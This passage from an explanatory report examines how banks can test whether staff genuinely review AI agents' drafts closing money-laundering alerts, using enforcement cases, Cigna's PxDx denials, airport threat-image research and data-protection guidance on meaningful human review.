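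This case is useful to a bank with AI agents because the system had clearly closed the alerts without human review. The OCC could therefore ask directly whether the system's logic was sound. If an investigator had clicked "approve" on each closure, the OCC would first have had to work out whether the approvals had added anything.

### What the checks found and what they missed

Only the Coinbase case is a real test of QA sampling. Coinbase's QA team reviewed closed alerts, found poor work and prompted an outside audit that measured it. A sample also detected poor work in FINRA's 2016 examination of Canaccord, but an examiner drew that sample. In both cases the poor work was widespread and visible in the files.

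The checks that failed were mostly reviews of the whole programme: Canaccord's annual independent tests, the outside examiners in Texas and Community Federal's internal audit. These cases don't show that sampling failed, because no published figure shows how many closed alerts the testers re-investigated, if any. Regulators criticised Canaccord's testers and Community Federal's auditor for leaving the riskiest work largely untested, a problem that larger samples of the work they did test would not have fixed.

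None of the four cases involves a person approving an AI agent's draft. But each one left signs of trouble that someone could have noticed, and it is possible to ask whether those signs would still be there if an agent drafted every closure and the approver read nothing:

| Sign of trouble | Where it appeared | With unread agent drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Files that fail a quality check | Coinbase | Mostly gone, because the agent writes complete files |
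| Years without an escalation | Canaccord | Gone, because the approver accepts the agent's escalations |
| Reviews that took seconds | Canaccord | Still there, if the software records the time |
| Reports that nobody marked as reviewed | Canaccord | Gone, because approving takes one click |
| An impossible caseload | CommunityBank of Texas | Hard to judge, because the bank expects fast approvals |
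| A system closing nearly everything | Community Federal | Hidden behind the approvers' names |

Most of these signs come from work that someone visibly left undone. A good agent does that work even if the approver does not do theirs, so a bank that relied on these four firms' experience would be watching for the wrong signs.

The selection of cases makes sampling look both better and worse than it is. The public record leaves out many successes, because a firm whose QA team finds a fault, corrects it and files the late SARs will probably never appear in an order. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Coinbase had a backlog its regulator could count, and Canaccord had records its regulator asked to see. The careless team described earlier has no backlog and a complete set of signed files, so a regulator would have little reason to investigate it.

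## Evidence from outside the file: activity logs, seeded alerts and withheld drafts

If an agent wrote every file, the only warning sign from the enforcement cases that would still be clearly visible is the time staff spent on each review, and only if the software recorded it. A bank can look for evidence outside the file by logging what approvers do, planting drafts it knows are wrong, or making investigators decide some alerts before they see the agent's view.

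### What an activity log records

Case-management software can record what an approver does between opening a draft and accepting it. The audit trails that vendors advertise mostly cover the agent, so a bank may have to ask for a log of the approver's activity separately.

| Measure | Possible sign of an unread draft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | The approver accepts a long draft in seconds | The alert repeats one that the approver investigated last week |
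| Source records opened | None | The draft displays the key record on the same screen |
| Edits to the draft | None in hundreds of drafts | The drafts needed none |
| Runs of rapid approvals | Thirty in a row at the end of a shift | The approver read them earlier and approved them together |

Edits are the weakest signal in the activity logs, because they depend so much on how people like to write. Review time is more useful, but comparing it with the team's average works poorly, because if everybody rushes, the average falls and nobody stands out. Reading speed gives a fixed minimum. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds to read, so someone who accepts it after ten seconds has had time to read about 40 words. But a good approver may skip the agent's draft and go straight to the statement that decides the case, so the bank should also check which records the approver opened.

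A simple rule is to send a closure to targeted re-review if the approver accepted the draft within 30 seconds without opening a source record. If the software lets people approve 50 drafts with one click, the rule should count the review time for each draft as zero.

Suppose this rule flags 90% of unread sign-offs and 5% of careful ones, mostly on easy alerts. In the illustrative team, where each investigator signs off about 833 closures a month, a careful investigator would get about 42 flags. One who reads only half the drafts would get nearly 400, and one who skips one in ten would get about 112. Because the log covers all 833 closures and QA re-reviews only about 42, differences that would take QA years to find can appear in the log within a month.

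However, re-reviewing the flagged closures will not usually confirm the suspicion. If the agent is wrong 0.2% of the time, the investigator who left half the drafts unread signed off, on average, fewer than one wrong closure among them, so nearly every flagged file will pass. The re-review is still worth doing because it may find a customer whom the bank should have reported, but a run of passes doesn't show that the approver read the drafts. A better test is to ask the approver, within a day or two, what persuaded them to close a few of the flagged alerts.

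The 5% false-alarm rate will also differ between people. An expert who has cleared alerts on garden centres for ten years needs less time than a newcomer, and may get more flags despite being the better investigator. One way to tell the expert from the rubber-stamper is to check whether their time varies with difficulty. The expert may spend 20 seconds on a repeat alert and 15 minutes on a new signatory with an outgoing wire, while someone who reads nothing will take about the same time over both.

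An approver who knows how the logs are checked can leave a draft open for a while before accepting it, or open each cited statement for two seconds. The bank could respond by recording scrolling and mouse movements, but this is more intrusive and still does not show that the approver read anything. Logs therefore work best on staff who do not expect anyone to look at them, because staff who are judged on their logs have a reason to make them look good.

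### Seconds per denial at Cigna

A well-known case of timing data exposing reviewers who signed off cases without reading them comes from American health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) at the insurer Cigna. Software compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denial.

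According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the period, which at the average speed would have taken about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

No one can assess a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the timing alone is strong evidence that the records weren't assessed. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

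Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and uses no artificial intelligence. It also says its doctors review the claims where the codes do not match, but does not say how long the reviews take.

The timing shows how little the doctors read, but not how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's list was sound, most of the unread denials may have been right. Some errors came to light because patients could appeal, whereas nobody appeals against the closure of a money-laundering alert. Even so, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, had to go to an outside reviewer, who decided seven months after his blood test that it had been medically necessary.

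Cigna tracked how fast its doctors cleared PxDx cases and sent them the results in monthly scorecards. A later ProPublica report describes dashboards that also set times for other decisions, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. One doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they could not review these requests properly in that time. A bank that expects its agent to cut review time by 90% could make the same mistake and treat a two-second approval as good productivity.

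Since then there has mostly been litigation. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress wrote to Cigna soon after the report, suggesting that PxDx was leaving patients to pay for care that their insurance should cover. Patients also sued in California. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge allowed some of their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed in 2025, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed all the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims had broken employee benefits law.

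A fourth plaintiff's claims ended in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Later that month the parties asked the court for slightly later deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients proposed to file their request for a class action on 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027, so a court may not decide for some time whether what the doctors did counts as a review. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

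### Measuring the catch rate with seeded alerts

A bank can measure how many wrong drafts its approvers catch by planting some. Leigh Coney, a consultant whom American Banker quotes, recommends injecting errors into AI outputs from time to time, tracking whether reviewers notice, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. For closed alerts, it could work like this:

1. QA takes alerts that need escalation and attaches drafts that propose closing them. The mistakes should resemble the agent's own, such as a missing list of signatories, a misread statement or an ignored account.
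2. QA places these alerts at random in the normal queue and lists them in a register that approvers cannot see.
3. The software records whether each approver escalates the alert or signs off the draft.
4. QA removes the alert before anyone acts on the decision and later tells the approver the result.

If approvers catch 40 of 50 seeded alerts, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The careful team described earlier needed a year of overrides and QA samples to get an interval nearly as narrow. Seeding also works when the agent is very accurate, because the bank supplies the errors itself.

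Fifty seeds a month come to about four for each of 12 investigators. That is too few to tell an investigator who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60%, but enough to expose someone who reads nothing. An approver who catches 80% of errors would miss four out of four only about once in 600 times. Even among 12 such approvers, there is only about a 2% chance that any of them would do so in a given month. (If the four happen to be unusually hard, it will be more likely.)

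The bank must also count unnecessary escalations, because an approver who escalates everything will catch every seed.

### What airports have learned from false bombs

No bank appears to have published results from seeded alerts, but many airports have done something similar for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks wrong, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a test. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level must have more training.

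The largest test of whether these scores mean anything is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 728 screeners' responses to about 1.2 million projected threats at a European airport over four years. To see whether the scores reflected real differences between people, they repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether those who did well in one half also did well in the other. This gives a reliability figure from 0, where the differences are all luck, to 1, where luck plays no part.

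Reliability rises with the number of tests. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long raises the figure to:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that level took an average of 214 projected threats per screener.

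At four seeds a month, a bank investigator would take about two years to reach 100. Reaching 100 in six months would take about 17 seeds a month per investigator, or 200 for the team, which is 2% of the drafts and within the range that airports use. At 17 a month, reaching 214 would take just over a year. Both totals are only rough guides for a bank, because the number of seeds needed depends on how much its investigators differ.

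Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the smuggled item. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Similarly, a bank's approvers will probably catch fewer of the agent's real errors than of the planted ones.

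### When staff recognise the tests

Threats projected into X-ray images of baggage do not always look real. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun may lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with projected threats and judged that 34% contained a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario.

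The faults made only a small difference. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this fault, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

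Approvers might recognize a seeded alert because the customer number is in the wrong format, or because the customer has no accounts in the bank's other systems. The wrong format is the more harmful clue, since an approver who spots it in the draft can catch every seed without investigating anything. An approver who discovers that the accounts don't exist has at least looked for them. Disguised versions of old alerts that the team wrongly closed are probably better seeds than invented customers, but the bank has to create matching records for the approver to find.

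Staff may also memorize the tests. The airport had about 1,000 projected threats in each of its two libraries and replaced at least 10% of them a year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because the screeners' scores had become more alike. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had remembered the images, and they advise replacing the easiest images when the hit rate approaches 90%. Bank investigators talk to each other, so a bank should retire each seeded alert after a few uses.

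Testing can also improve behaviour. People often miss things that rarely appear, so planting more of them may keep approvers alert, and feedback tells approvers how they are doing. But baggage screeners who learn that a suspicious image was not a test may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A bank can avoid a similar mistake by telling approvers about a seeded alert only after the bank has finished with it, and by never telling them that an alert is "not a test".

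### Keeping the tests out of real reports

If an approver escalates a seeded alert, an investigator may spend days on an invented customer or even file a SAR on one. The software should therefore stop every seeded alert as soon as the approver has made a decision on it. QA should also remove the seeds from the figures it gives to the board and examiners, from the population for its monthly sample, and from any past cases the agent can search.

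Using a live alert that the bank already considers suspicious is the most realistic option and the most dangerous, because the bank can't delay escalation until an approver notices the problem. Someone has to start the real investigation before the test draft enters the queue, and the approver's decision must not affect it.

Realistic seeds also take time to make. If each takes two hours, 50 a month will need 100 hours.

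### Withholding the draft

Seeded alerts measure how approvers respond to invented errors. To learn about the agent's actual errors, the bank can withhold a random share of drafts and have investigators decide those alerts themselves. The investigator gathers the evidence, records a decision with reasons, and only then sees the draft. A third person settles any disagreement. The bank should also withhold some drafts that propose escalation, so that investigators cannot infer the agent's view from a missing draft.

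Withholding some drafts can provide the measurement that QA lacks, the agent's error rate. Suppose the careful and careless teams described earlier, whose QA results were the same, each withhold 500 of their 10,000 proposed closures. On average, the careful team's 500 contain five wrong drafts and the careless team's contain one. If the investigators recognise all of these errors, the bank gets an agent error rate of 1% for the careful team and 0.2% for the careless team. With these rates, the earlier formula gives catch rates of about 80% for the careful team and zero for the careless team.

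The estimate is rough because five wrong drafts in 500 are compatible with an agent error rate between 0.3% and 2.3%. Even if the bank knew its wrong-closure rate exactly, the careful team's catch rate could be between about 38% and 92%. After a quarter, the range would narrow to 64–88%. If investigators miss errors when working alone, the bank will underestimate both the agent's error rate and the investigators' catch rate.

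The bank can also compare how often investigators disagree with the agent with and without seeing its draft. Suppose that without the draft they escalate 3% of the alerts the agent would close, but they override only 0.2% of the drafts they see. They may be deferring to the agent, or the drafts may contain evidence that properly settled their doubts. The third person's rulings would help show which. If most of the escalations made without a draft were unnecessary, the drafts were improving the decisions.

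The brain-scan and pathology studies described earlier made much the same comparison. Some participants gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one, so the comparison can detect undue influence. But the brain-scan readers were far from perfect when working alone, so a bank cannot assume that its investigators' unaided decisions are correct. Nobody appears to have published such a trial on money-laundering alerts.

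The main drawback of withholding drafts is the extra time. If an alert takes 20 minutes without the agent and two with it, withholding 500 drafts a month adds 150 hours of work, not counting the third person's. But the exercise also keeps investigators in practice, which should make them better at catching the agent's errors.

The main weakness of withholding drafts is that investigators know when a draft is missing, so they may work hard on those alerts and approve all the others unread. Someone who also closes the alerts that have no draft without looking at them is easier to catch, because the file will contain only what that person wrote.

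### What regulators accept as a human decision

Data protection law in Britain and the EU has special rules for significant decisions about people that software makes alone. These rules may rarely apply to closed alerts, because closing an alert normally has no effect on the customer, but they could matter if an agent's draft led a bank to shut someone's account. They are useful here because regulators have had to explain when a person's approval counts as a decision.

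The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, considers a decision solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Its recruitment guidance describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. According to the ICO, only the first decision has meaningful human involvement, even though both belong to the same process. The same distinction would presumably apply to an approver who reads one draft in three.

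According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance requires review to be more than a "token gesture". In every case, the reviewer must act while the decision can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system's limitations, and take the relevant data into account. QA cannot meet these requirements for the approver, because it looks at a small sample after the decisions are final.

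In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI system, record what reviewers considered in making their decisions, and give them a manageable caseload. Data Protection Report (2019) noted ICO advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

*Human review* suggests but does not require "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". As written, the reviewer gets the misleading information only after disagreeing. It would be more useful to supply a misleading output and see whether the reviewer disagrees, as seeded alerts do, and the ICO may have meant this. The page sets no minimum time per decision or target catch rate.

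The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance in July 2025 that requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An approver who read the agent's whole draft but nothing else would not meet this requirement. The draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), also drew on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

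Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the output of PxDx, a program used in health insurance, would find it difficult to comply with state law. The US guidance for banks described in earlier sections has no similar test for sign-off on an agent's draft.

### The detectors compared

The hours in this table are for the illustrative team with 10,000 closures a month, using the times assumed so far.

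| Detector | What it observes | Monthly cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random open re-review | Whether the file supports the closure | 167 hours for 500 closures | Cannot separate an accurate agent from a careful approver |
| Blind re-review | Whether a fresh investigation reaches the same decision | About 49 hours for 50 closures | Covers few closures and does not show whether the approver read the draft |
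| Activity logs | How long the approver took and which records they opened | Little once the software records it, plus 17 hours for 50 targeted re-reviews | Cannot tell reading from an open screen |
| Seeded alerts | The share of planted errors that approvers catch | About 100 hours to make 50 | Approvers may recognise the tests, or the agent's real errors may be harder to spot |
| Withheld drafts | How often the agent is wrong, and what investigators decide without it | About 150 hours for 500 drafts, plus the third person's time | Does not show how investigators treat the drafts they do see |
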